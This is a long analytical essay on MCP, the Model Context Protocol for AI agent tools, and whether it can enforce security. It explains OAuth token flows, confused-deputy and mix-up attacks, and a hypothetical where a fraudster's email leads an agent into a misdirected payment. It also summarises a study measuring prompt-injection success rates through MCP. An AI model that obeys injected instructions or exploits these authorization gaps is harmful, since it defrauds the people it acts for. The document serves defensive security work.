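# Whether a Protocol Such as MCP Can Be a Security Boundary for AI Agents

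## What MCP is and what a security boundary has to do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets applications built on large language models find and use outside tools. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools: it requests an operation, receives the result and selects the next step, often for many steps without a person watching each one. Without a common standard, a developer who wants an agent to search a mailbox and query a database has to write separate connecting code for each. MCP defines one message format that any application or tool provider can implement. Its designers took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which standardized how code editors communicate with tools for different programming languages.

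A message format can connect an agent to tools, but it is much less clear that it can keep the agent from using them in ways nobody permitted.

### Origin, governance and use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP as open source in November 2024. David Soria Parra, one of its inventors, is still a lead maintainer, along with Den Delimarsky. In *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026), they count more than 2,500 contributors.

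In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded together. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects. The maintainers who ran MCP before the donation still decide what goes into the protocol, with proposals from the community (Model Context Protocol project, 2025). In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and American Express.

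MCP is widely used, but the figures are rough. At the time of the donation, the project reported 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) put downloads of its main SDKs at close to half a billion a month. Downloads overstate the number of people involved because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. Counts of calls are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) puts MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 at 98 times their January level, though that multiple doesn't show how many calls there were. At honeycomb.io, one of the companies that commented on the July release, agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries.

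Jaiswal (2026) recounts in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP was designed for a single desktop application talking to a program on the same machine over one long-lived connection, and that many early servers ran with no authorization. The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, dropped the long-lived session. Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it, so a company can run many copies of a server and let any of them answer.

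### One tool call from start to finish

MCP has three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a code editor. The host creates a client for each connection, and each client talks to exactly one server. The server offers tools and may run on the user's machine or remotely. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to see it or the other servers. *Architecture* also specifies that servers should be extremely easy to build, and it assigns the harder work, including consent and security policy, to the host.

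In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an assistant with three tools, each from a different server. `mail.read` opens messages in the accounts mailbox, `ledger.query` looks up invoices and supplier records, and `payment.create` sends money.

When the assistant starts, each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. Each definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The host adds the definitions to the model's input, and the model chooses tools largely by reading the descriptions. Whoever runs the server writes those descriptions, so a server can put text in front of the model before anyone calls a tool. Definitions may also include annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. Model Context Protocol's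 *Tools* (2026) requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

A clerk asks the assistant how much the company owes Harlow Paper, a supplier. The host gives the model the question and the tool definitions. The model has no direct access to the ledger, so it produces a structured request that names `ledger.query` and fills in the arguments. The host decides what to do with that request, and many hosts show it to the user first. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse it. If nothing stops the request, the client wraps it in a `tools/call` message and sends it to the server. The server checks the arguments, queries the database with whatever credentials it holds, and returns the result, which the client passes to the model. The model then answers the clerk or asks for another tool.

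How the message travels depends on the transport. With stdio, the client starts the ledger server itself, as a program on the clerk's computer. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client writes one JSON message per line to the program's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output, with no headers. Unless someone confines the program, the operating system gives it the clerk's own access to files and the network. Developers can narrow this a little. By default, the official Python library selects only the environment variables "safe to inherit", according to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* documentation. Environment variables are settings that a program passes to another program it starts, and people often keep passwords and keys in them. The default does not protect secrets in files.

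Over HTTP, the ledger server is an independent process that serves many clients at one web address. Each message is a separate web request. Its headers give the protocol version, the method (`tools/call`) and the name of the tool (`ledger.query`). Its body, without the metadata, looks like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "ledger.query",
            "arguments": {"supplier": "Harlow Paper", "status": "unpaid"}}}
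```

The headers repeat the method and the tool name from the body, so an intermediary can allow or refuse a call to `ledger.query` without parsing the body. A dishonest client could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body, so Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to compare the two and reject a mismatch.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports states that messages mean the same thing on either transport. The security arrangements around them differ a good deal. For example, MCP's authorization framework applies only to HTTP.

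### What makes a boundary

A security boundary is a line that a party cannot cross without permission, even if it tries. Many useful conventions don't meet this standard because they hold only as long as everyone's software follows them.

When many users began to share one machine, computer scientists worked out what a real security boundary needs. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, addressed the threat from malicious users who can write programs. Its answer was the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and everything they might read, change or run, and checks each attempt against what the user may do. An implementation must meet three requirements: the system must always invoke it, those subject to it must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

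These requirements are hard to meet. Even a good check fails the requirement of constant invocation if an agent can bypass it. It fails the requirement against tampering if the agent can edit the file where its host stores permissions. A language model is far too large to meet the size requirement, because nobody can inspect billions of parameters and establish that the model will refuse every forbidden request.

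Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made complete mediation a design principle, which means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. They were suspicious of designs that save time by storing the result of a check, because the stored result becomes wrong when the authority changes. MCP deployments have a similar problem. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warned that a server a user has already approved can often change its capabilities, or the data it reaches, without new approval.

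Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the standard statement of least privilege, which is that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The principle limits the damage when some other check fails. An assistant that reports what the company owes has to read the ledger, but it doesn't need to send money. If it has no means of sending money, no email can make it send a payment.

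Authorization, which determines what a party may do, depends on authentication, which establishes who that party is. A system can authenticate parties correctly and still neglect authorization entirely. The NSA found that many MCP implementations omit authentication, and that those that have it often don't distinguish between permission to read a record and permission to change or delete it.

Some servers have to remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, so they give the model an identifier to send back later. The specification's guidance on tools describes this identifier as "a name, not a capability". A server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authorization on every call, and should not treat knowing the identifier as permission to access the basket.

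### Confused deputies and injected instructions

A system can check every permission correctly and still allow an action it should have blocked. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. When the compiler tried to open it, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed it, and the output overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the user's request.

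Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own privileged position, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The authority from its position was ambient authority, which a program has merely because it runs where access or credentials are available. An unconfined MCP server on the clerk's computer has ambient authority too. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies an object and confers the right to use it. With capabilities, a user without a right to the billing file would have had no reference to it to give the compiler.

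Agents are open to a broader version of the same trick, called prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, message or tool description as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because the model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and every document it opens as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to separate what it should obey from what it should only read. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group, describes how attackers can hide instructions in databases and documents that a server then fetches during normal operation. The group also warns developers against building overly permissive tools in the belief that the model will use them sensibly. Attackers can manipulate a model's trained refusals, models make errors of judgment, and someone may later swap in a weaker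 model.

Hardy's user had to find the one argument that the compiler passed along unchecked. Any text an agent reads may misdirect it, and the misuse can extend to everything its tools can reach. An agent is therefore a likely confused deputy, probably more so than most conventional programs.

Agents can have this weakness without MCP. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) argues that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether the command-line tool came through MCP or with the host. The project argues that MCP makes it easier to combine tools from several servers in one session, and that the danger comes from the combination. A mail reader is fairly harmless alone, and so is a payment tool that acts only on the clerk's typed instructions. Reviewing each server separately would therefore miss the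 problem.

### Three meanings of "establish"

The architecture page for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes MCP as "maintaining clear security boundaries", but the project acknowledges in the specification's overview that MCP "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Both can be true, because a protocol might establish a boundary in at least three senses.

A protocol might state a security rule, as MCP does when it requires servers to implement proper access controls. Customers can then demand that servers follow the rule, and testers can check whether they do, but the rule has no effect on a server whose developer never read it.

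A protocol such as MCP might carry the evidence needed to apply a security rule: who is calling, which service a token is valid for, which tool the model wants to use, and with what arguments. The header that names the tool is one example. Having a standard place for these facts is very useful because a gateway would otherwise have to work them out separately for every product. But the evidence has no effect until some component reads it and acts on it.

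A protocol might instead refuse the forbidden act, though strictly speaking only running code can do that. MCP comes closest when it requires software to refuse, as with the mismatched headers, which a conforming server must reject with an error. That guarantee holds only if the server conforms. Encryption gives a stronger guarantee, because an eavesdropper without the key cannot read the message, whatever software they run. It is hard to see how most rules about agents could be enforced this way; for example, no cryptographic key works only for payments to honest suppliers.

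A proposal to strengthen MCP with new fields or stricter wording can improve the rule and the evidence without settling who refuses requests that break the rule.

### The supplier's email

In the accounts department, the mail and payment servers run remotely over HTTP, and the ledger server runs on the clerk's machine over stdio. The clerk is authorized to pay suppliers, and the assistant acts with the clerk's authority. The clerk asks the assistant to go through the supplier mail and deal with anything routine. One message appears to come from Harlow Paper but was sent by a fraudster. It announces new bank details and tells the reader to pay the outstanding invoice into the new account today.

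The model reads the message through `mail.read`. It calls `ledger.query` and finds that the invoice is real and unpaid. Then it calls `payment.create` with the correct amount and the fraudster's account number.

Each of these messages is valid MCP. Authentication succeeds throughout, because the clerk, the assistant and the servers are who they claim to be. Authorization also succeeds if it only checks access to the tool, because the clerk is allowed to make payments. But nobody with authority has approved a payment to this account. A check at any of the following points could block it.

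| Point | What could refuse | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | A filter that withholds or flags the message | Sender and wording, much of it the fraudster's choice |
| Model | Training that leads it to treat the email as information only | The whole conversation, including the fraudster's text |
| Host | A confirmation prompt, or a rule against payments in a session that has read outside mail | The conversation, the source of each text, the proposed arguments |
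| Runtime | A sandbox that closes other routes to the payment service | Files, programs and network addresses |
| Credentials | An issuer or broker that supplies no payment credential for this task | The caller's identity, the token's audience and scope |
| Gateway | A policy on tool, amount or payee | The call, its arguments and any records the gateway can consult |
| Payment server | A comparison of the account number with the approved supplier record | The call, the caller's permissions, the company's records |
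| Bank | A hold until a second person approves | The final payment order |

The model has the most context of anything in the table, but it is the worst candidate for an enforcement point because the attacker writes part of its input. Good training is worthwhile because it makes a bad payment less likely, but it does not pass Anderson's tests. The payment server is a much better candidate, even though it may have no information about the email. It doesn't have to detect an injection, only check whether the account number matches the one on file.

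The confirmation prompt is harder to judge. The host can show the clerk exactly what the model proposes, but a clerk who sees the right supplier and amount may well approve the payment without noticing that the bank details have changed. This kind of fraud fooled people long before agents existed. The Coalition for Secure AI also describes consent fatigue, in which users who see many prompts start to approve them by reflex.

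An order can also bypass most of the controls in the table. Suppose the assistant can run shell commands, and a file on the clerk's machine contains a key for the bank's payment interface. The model could then send the order directly to the bank without a `tools/call` message, so neither the gateway's policy nor the payment server's comparison would run. The bank could still stop the payment, as could a sandbox that blocked the assistant's access to the file or the network route.

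## What the MCP specification requires and what it leaves open

Every message in the fraudulent payment was valid, so no component broke the specification by letting it through. The specification does require refusals in other cases, mostly in its rules on authorization. In the specification, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks one that an implementer may depart from for good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. Model Context Protocol's overview gives the words these meanings only when they are capitalized. The overview also includes the principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, so a host can ignore the principle and still conform.

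### Five revisions

MCP names its revisions by date. The first, 2024-11-05, had no authorization framework, so developers had to design their own or go without. The second, 2025-03-26, added an authorization document (file list in Model Context Protocol, 2025). That document builds on OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application act on someone's account without learning the password. The user logs in at a trusted service, the authorization server, and approves the request. The authorization server then issues the application an access token, normally a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it.

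Under the March design, clients looked for the authorization server at the MCP server's own address, which was awkward for companies that already ran a central login service. Revision 2025-06-18 separated the two roles. According to IntuitionLabs, it formally made the MCP server an OAuth resource server, which accepts tokens but doesn't have to issue them. The revision also tied each token to the server it was meant for, a requirement that *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates to mid-2025.

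The 2025-11-25 revision made it easier for clients and servers with no earlier relationship to connect. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) lists a new way for clients to identify themselves, consent that users can give in stages, and a requirement for explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server. It also describes Cross App Access, which moves the authorization decision from the individual to the organization.

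Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the current revision as the fifth. The revision's authorization changes mostly tighten existing steps. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists a check on which authorization server sent a response and a ban on using one authorization server's client credentials at another. No later revision had appeared by late November 2026. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) plan two releases a year.

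### How the client gets a token

Suppose the accounts department's payment server is at `https://pay.example.com/mcp` and also offers `payment.list`, which shows past payments. The clerk has just connected the assistant to it and asks what the company paid last week. The client has no token yet, so the server refuses its first request:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://pay.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
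  scope="payments:read"
```

Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the refusal includes the name of the permission the client needs, called a scope, and the address of a metadata document. That document lists the authorization servers that the payment server trusts. If the refusal gives no address, the client looks for the document in standard locations.

The Agentic AI Foundation values this step because an agent never has to guess where to request permission, and nobody can persuade it to ask in the wrong place. That is true when the MCP server is honest, but a malicious server writes its own metadata and can name an authorization server that its owner controls. It can also list addresses inside a company's network to try to get the client to fetch them. MCP's security guidance therefore recommends that clients block requests to private addresses.

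The client next fetches the authorization server's metadata document, which includes an identifier called the issuer. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client must reject the document unless this issuer is identical to the one the client used to build the document's address. A document from `attacker.example` that gives its issuer as `honest.example` fails this check.

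The authorization server must also identify the application making the request. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives first preference to details that the client and authorization server arranged in advance. Without those, the client should use a Client ID Metadata Document. The client's identifier is then a web address, such as `https://assistant.example.com/oauth/client.json`, where its developer publishes the application's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may send replies. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that the identifier inside matches the web address exactly. An older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets a client register itself and receive an identifier immediately. The project has deprecated this method, which means it still works but new software should not adopt it.

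A metadata document proves that someone controls a web domain, but not which program on the clerk's computer is making the request. Desktop applications usually receive replies at `localhost`, the machine's address for itself. Another program on the same machine can present the assistant's metadata address and wait for the reply there, and the clerk will see the assistant's name on the consent page. The authorization server must display the hostname that will receive the reply, but that would be `localhost` for both the real assistant and the impostor.

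The client now opens the authorization server's page in the clerk's browser. The clerk logs in, reads the assistant's request to view payments, and approves it. This consent covers an application and a set of scopes, not individual operations, so a clerk who once allows the assistant to make payments hasn't approved any particular recipient.

The authorization server returns a short-lived code through the browser, and the client exchanges it for a token. A thief might intercept the code, so OAuth has a protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client creates a secret at the start and sends only a scrambled version of it. To redeem the code, the client must present the original secret, which the thief doesn't have. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to use PKCE and to stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't show support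 for it.

PKCE doesn't stop a mix-up attack, in which a client sends an attacker's authorization server a code issued by a legitimate one. The attack starts when the client connects to a service whose authorization server belongs to the attacker. That server redirects the clerk's browser to the legitimate server, where the clerk may well approve a familiar-looking request. The client still treats the attacker's server as the one that issued the code, so it sends the code and the PKCE secret there.

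As a defence, the client records the expected issuer before the browser opens. The authorization server should include its issuer in the response's `iss` field. The client compares the two values character for character and must stop if they differ. In announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) argued that this kind of attack is more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers.

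Authorization servers SHOULD send `iss` but don't have to, which leaves a gap in this defence. If the response has no `iss` and the server's metadata doesn't advertise support for it, the client proceeds without the check. A legitimate authorization server running outdated software therefore leaves its users exposed, even if their clients follow the specification. The project expects a later revision to make the field compulsory.

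Finally, the client sends the code and the PKCE secret to the authorization server, along with a `resource` parameter containing the payment server's address. The authorization server can then issue a token for the payment server alone.

### One request accepted and one refused

MCP doesn't fix the format of a token. Many authorization servers issue a signed JSON document, and the clerk's might contain this:

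```
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "sub": "clerk-14",
 "client_id": "https://assistant.example.com/oauth/client.json",
 "aud": "https://pay.example.com/mcp",
 "scope": "payments:read",
 "exp": 1796464800}
```

The audience, `aud`, is the service that may accept the token. The scope is what the token permits there, and `exp` is the time it expires. The client must send the token with every HTTP request, and the server must validate it before processing the request. A request to list payments passes:

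```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: payment.list

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
```

A request to make a payment with the same token fails. The audience is correct, but the scope is too narrow:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: payment.create

HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
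WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="payments:create",
  resource_metadata="https://pay.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The audience check limits what an attacker who compromises one service can do to another. If an attacker takes over the mail server, they get every token the assistant sends there. Those tokens have the mail server as their audience, so the payment server must reject them. Without the check, an attacker who broke into the least secure service could use its tokens at any other service that accepted them.

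The payment server needs access to the bank's programming interface, and the easiest way to get it would be to forward the clerk's token. This misuse of the token is called token passthrough. The specification forbids it and requires the payment server to use a separate token issued by the bank's authorization server. Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for the ban. The bank might wrongly assume that the payment server had already checked the token. The bank's logs might attribute the request to the wrong party, making a later investigation harder. And if the payment server forwards any token it receives, a thief with a stolen token can use the server as a relay to extract data.

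Audience checks depend on the authorization server too. According to the specification's security considerations, the benefit applies only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must send the `resource` parameter in any case, but an authorization server that ignores it may issue a token with no suitable audience. A conforming MCP server then has to reject the token unless it can verify in some other way that the token was meant for it. Because this rejection stops the product from working and the check is easy to delete, some developers will presumably delete it.

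The audience check also does not stop a thief from presenting a stolen payment token to the payment server. For that case, the specification relies on secure storage and recommends short-lived tokens.

The security guidance also describes a confused deputy problem in the consent process. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed OAuth identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may store the approval and skip its consent page the next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and lure the user to a link that restarts the process. The outside service skips the consent page, and the attacker's client gets access that the user never approved for it. To prevent this, the proxy must get each user's consent for each client, record it, and check that record before sending the user to the outside service.

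### Step-up authorization

If the clerk does want to pay an invoice, the client can respond to the 403 above by returning to the authorization server for a token with more permissions. This is called step-up authorization. The challenge in the 403 response names only `payments:create`. Under the current revision, the client requests that scope along with the ones it requested before, so the new token covers both reading and paying.

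Without the union, the client could get a token that allows it to make payments but not list them. The next request to list payments would trigger another challenge, and the clerk would see one consent page after another. The union also means the server doesn't have to keep a record of which scopes each client already has.

The drawback is that permissions accumulate. If the assistant makes one legitimate payment in the morning, its client may still hold a token for making payments in the afternoon, when the model opens the fraudster's email. That token lets the fraudulent call through, whereas before the step-up the call would have met a 403 and probably a consent page. The flow has no matching step for giving a scope back. Access tokens expire, but a client may hold a refresh token, which lets it get a new one without another login.

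The union includes scopes the client requested, even if nobody granted them. Under a literal reading, a permission that the clerk declined last week could reappear on the next consent page. The guidance advises clients to remember recent refusals, but only to avoid repeated attempts.

The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns against broad tokens because a thief who gets one can use everything it covers. It recommends starting with a minimal set of low-risk scopes and adding others when an operation first needs them. Yet its "recommended approach" for servers is to include related scopes in each challenge, so that the user sees fewer prompts. If the first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope that the server lists as supported. The guidance justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes it needs, and that the authorization server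 and the user can still grant fewer. It describes the result as "following the principle of least privilege", which seems to overstate how limited the requested access is.

Accumulating some scopes to reduce the number of prompts is reasonable when the scopes only allow reading, but much harder to justify when they allow payments. A client could keep a separate short-lived token for payments and discard it after use. This would conform to the specification, which lets clients handle a scope error in other appropriate ways, but nothing requires it.

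### The stateless core

Under the 2025-11-25 revision, a client that used HTTP began with an `initialize` message. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client repeated in a header on every later request. This usually tied the client to the copy of the server that issued the identifier. The current revision removes this exchange and the session, so each request now carries the protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's name in a field called `_meta`. The client reports this name itself, so a server shouldn't base permissions on it.

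Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server also MUST NOT infer from a shared connection or stdio process that two requests belong to the same conversation, because clients may mix unrelated requests on one connection.

MCP no longer has protocol sessions for an attacker to hijack, but an attacker who guesses or steals an identifier issued by a server, such as a shopping basket ID, may still reach another user's data. The specification recommends storing the data under a key that combines the identifier with the user's ID from the verified token, so that a stolen identifier alone doesn't give access.

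Mindgard (2026), a security company, calls the new design "a pretty big change to where security state lives". It singles out Tasks, an extension for long-running work in which a server issues a task identifier that the client uses to check progress. The MCP project removed the method for listing tasks because, without sessions, it had no safe way to limit the list to one caller's tasks. Akamai credits the revision with ending session hijacking at the protocol level but warns that state managed by each application creates new opportunities for abuse.

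Servers can no longer contact the user at will either. Under the old design, a server could send its own requests to the client over a connection that stayed open. Now, if a server needs an answer during a call, it returns a result marked `input_required` with its question. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. A server can therefore ask a question only in response to a call that the user or the agent started. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. This helps prevent accidents, but the server gets the answer only through the client and cannot verify that a person gave it.

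The project deprecated two older features that might look like security controls. One, called roots, let a server ask the client which directories or other locations it should work in. The answer didn't restrict the server's access, so a local server with the clerk's full access could read the rest of the disk whatever the client replied. The project now suggests passing locations as tool arguments or setting them in the server's configuration, but a server can ignore those too.

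The other feature, sampling, let a server request text from the host's model. Servers could use AI without an account with a model provider, but they could also send their own prompts to the host's model. Model Context Protocol's overview of the 2025-11-25 revision said that users must approve each sampling request and should control the prompt and what the server could see of the result. Servers are now supposed to call a model provider directly. This removes one way for them to send prompts to the host's model, but it also leaves the host with no approval step for what they send to the provider. Roots and sampling will keep working for at least twelve months after the July release.

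### What remains open

The largest gap is that authorization is OPTIONAL. A server reachable over HTTP SHOULD follow MCP's authorization framework if it supports authorization at all, so a payment server that accepts calls from anyone who can connect may still conform to MCP. The June 2025 revision had the same rule (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and later work on tokens has not changed it.

Servers on the stdio transport SHOULD NOT use the authorization framework. They take their credentials from the environment instead. This makes some sense, because the client starts the server itself and there is no web request to carry a token. But it means the ledger server on the clerk's machine has no MCP audience check, scope challenge or consent page. If the environment contains a database password, the server can do whatever that password allows.

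The security guidance partly fills this gap at installation. A client that offers one-click setup of local servers must show the user the exact, full command it will run and get their approval. Few clerks could tell whether such a command is safe. The guidance recommends running the server in a sandbox (a SHOULD) but does not require it.

Where the framework does apply, it lets each server choose its own scope names and doesn't define what a scope such as `payments:create` covers. The specification also leaves out how the authorization server works internally. IntuitionLabs quotes the NSA's finding that MCP "currently lacks support for exchanging Role Based Access Control (RBAC) permissions at instantiation". Role-based access control gives people permissions according to their job, such as clerk or manager. Two organizations can therefore both claim to comply with MCP while enforcing quite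 different rules.

Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* argues that the 2026 changes strengthen how a client authenticates to a server but leave agent identity, per-request authorization, delegation and audit outside the specification. Tigera is a security vendor with an interest in reporting such gaps, but the maintainers' plans support its claim about agent identity. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists "agent identity and enterprise-ready security" among the priorities for future releases. Tigera's claim about per-request authorization needs some qualification, because the server must validate a token on every request. However, the specification has no general rule for deciding whether this caller should perform this operation with these arguments.

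MCP has no rule for deciding whether a permitted call is wise, which was the decision that mattered in the supplier's email example. According to the guidance, it is a common mistake to rely on a token's scopes without further authorization logic on the server, but the payment server's developer has to write that logic.

The project has acknowledged since the first revision of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) that MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles. Model Context Protocol's draft overview for 2026-07-28 still contained that sentence in mid-July, two weeks before release. The final text very probably keeps it, since the project had locked the release candidate in May. The project did, however, remove the controls on sampling from the list of principles.

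The table sets out who has to check each property, and the consequence if nobody does.

| Property | Who must check it | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The authorization server's metadata matches its issuer | Client | The client may trust a forged description of an honest service |
| The response came from the expected authorization server | Client, if the response includes `iss` | A mix-up attack can deliver the code to an attacker |
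| The reply address belongs to the registered client | Authorization server | The code can go to an attacker's address |
| The party redeeming a code is the one that requested it | Authorization server, using PKCE | A thief can turn an intercepted code into a token |
| The user approved this particular client | Authorization server, or the MCP server if it is a proxy | An attacker's client can benefit from someone else's consent |
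| The token's audience is this server | MCP server | A token stolen from one service works at another |
| The token's scope covers the operation | MCP server | Permission to read becomes permission to pay |
| A stored identifier belongs to the caller | MCP server | One user can reach another's data |
| A local server's startup command is acceptable | Client shows it, user approves it | An unknown program runs with the user's access |
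| The caller is authorized at all, where a server has not adopted the framework | Nobody, under MCP | Anyone who can reach the server can use its tools |
| A permitted call is wise | Nobody, under MCP | The fraudster receives the payment |

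## The case for building enforcement into the protocol

MCP's maintainers could close some of these gaps by making more checks compulsory. The main argument for doing this in the specification, rather than product by product, is that the specification affects every product that follows it. A bug in one server affects that server's users, and its developer can fix it, but even careful programmers reproduce a flaw in the specification when they follow it correctly. Fixes spread the same way. The July 2026 revision ended protocol-level session hijacking in every product that adopted it, even if the developer didn't know about the attack.

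Other agent protocols have flaws of this kind too. *A2ABreak* (2026) examined Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to delegate tasks to one another, by modeling its specification with 37 states and 76 transitions. Experts judged roughly a quarter of the candidate flaws to be false alarms, but eleven remained. In one of the two most severe, the original caller's identity is lost when several agents pass a task along. A2A's steering committee is working with the researchers to correct the specification, a change no single vendor could make for the others.

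Another argument for building enforcement into the protocol is compatibility. A company can already add its own checks on top of MCP, for instance by requiring a signed document that shows who approved a server. But if each vendor uses its own format, a server's owner has to publish a document for every vendor, and no host can read the ones made for other vendors. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, argues that only the owner of the specification can settle on one format. The argument is a good one, though Metere has an interest in it because Metere's company, Enclawed, already ships the mechanism that the paper proposes to standardize.

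### The AttestMCP experiment

The most direct attempt to measure how much MCP itself contributes to attacks comes from Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*. They identify three weaknesses in the first version of the specification:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and the client has no authority to consult about whether a declaration is true.
- Sampling let a server send text to the host's model under the label "user". None of the three hosts they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) marked such text as coming from a server.
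- Trust spreads between servers. The model receives every server's output in one context with no record of where each part came from, so a reply from one server can prompt a call to another.

They then ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing benchmarks for prompt injection, and wrote 137 new ones aimed at sampling and connections between servers. The agents used five servers, which handled files, Git repositories, a SQLite database and Slack messages, plus one hostile server built for the test. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they also gave the same models equivalent tools through direct function calls, with the same attack text and prompting style.

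The researchers also designed an extension called AttestMCP and repeated the evaluation with it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
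| Injection through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall, as reported | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Overall, attacks succeeded twice as often through MCP as through direct calls. The success rate also rose with the number of connected servers, from 47.8% when the hostile server was the only one to 78.3% when it was one of five.

It is not obvious why MCP should make so much difference. The model sees tool descriptions and results, which the experiment was supposed to hold constant, and never sees MCP's message format. Sampling adds a route that direct calls lack, but that doesn't explain why instructions hidden in retrieved data worked about 1.5 times as often. Nor does putting all the tools' output in one context, since an agent that calls several tools directly does that too. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to MCP's architecture without showing which step of it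 changes the model's behaviour. Their abstract gives the increase as 23–41%, which fits only two of the three comparable rows, and only if read as percentage points; the third row rose by 16.6 points.

AttestMCP adds several controls. Each server gets a certificate that lists what it may offer, such as tools or resources. Platform vendors such as Anthropic and JetBrains would issue the certificates after verifying that the applicant controls a web domain or an account at a package registry. Every message includes an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. A recipient with the same key can repeat the calculation to detect any change. A timestamp and a number that the sender never reuses let the client reject a recorded message that an attacker sends again. Sampling requests carry the name of the server that made them. Information from one server can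 flow into a call to another only if the user authorizes it. These controls add a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which hardly matters when the model takes at least half a second to respond.

All three models date from 2024, and the specification tested had no authorization framework, so the rates may be quite different for current models and servers.

Sampling is also being deprecated. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gave low adoption and complexity as the main reasons, and called sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features because it allowed prompt injection and data theft. If few clients ever supported it, most MCP users were never exposed to the attack that succeeded 67.2% of the time. Even so, the deprecation is probably the best example of how a protocol's owners can improve security. Removing a channel from the specification will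 eventually remove it from every product that keeps up with the specification, without requiring anyone to sign anything.

### Which part did the work

AttestMCP combines certificates, authenticated messages, origin labels and isolation between servers, and the paper has no results for certificates or signatures alone. It does have separate figures for isolation:

| Isolation between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
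|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flow at all | 8.7% | 61.8% |

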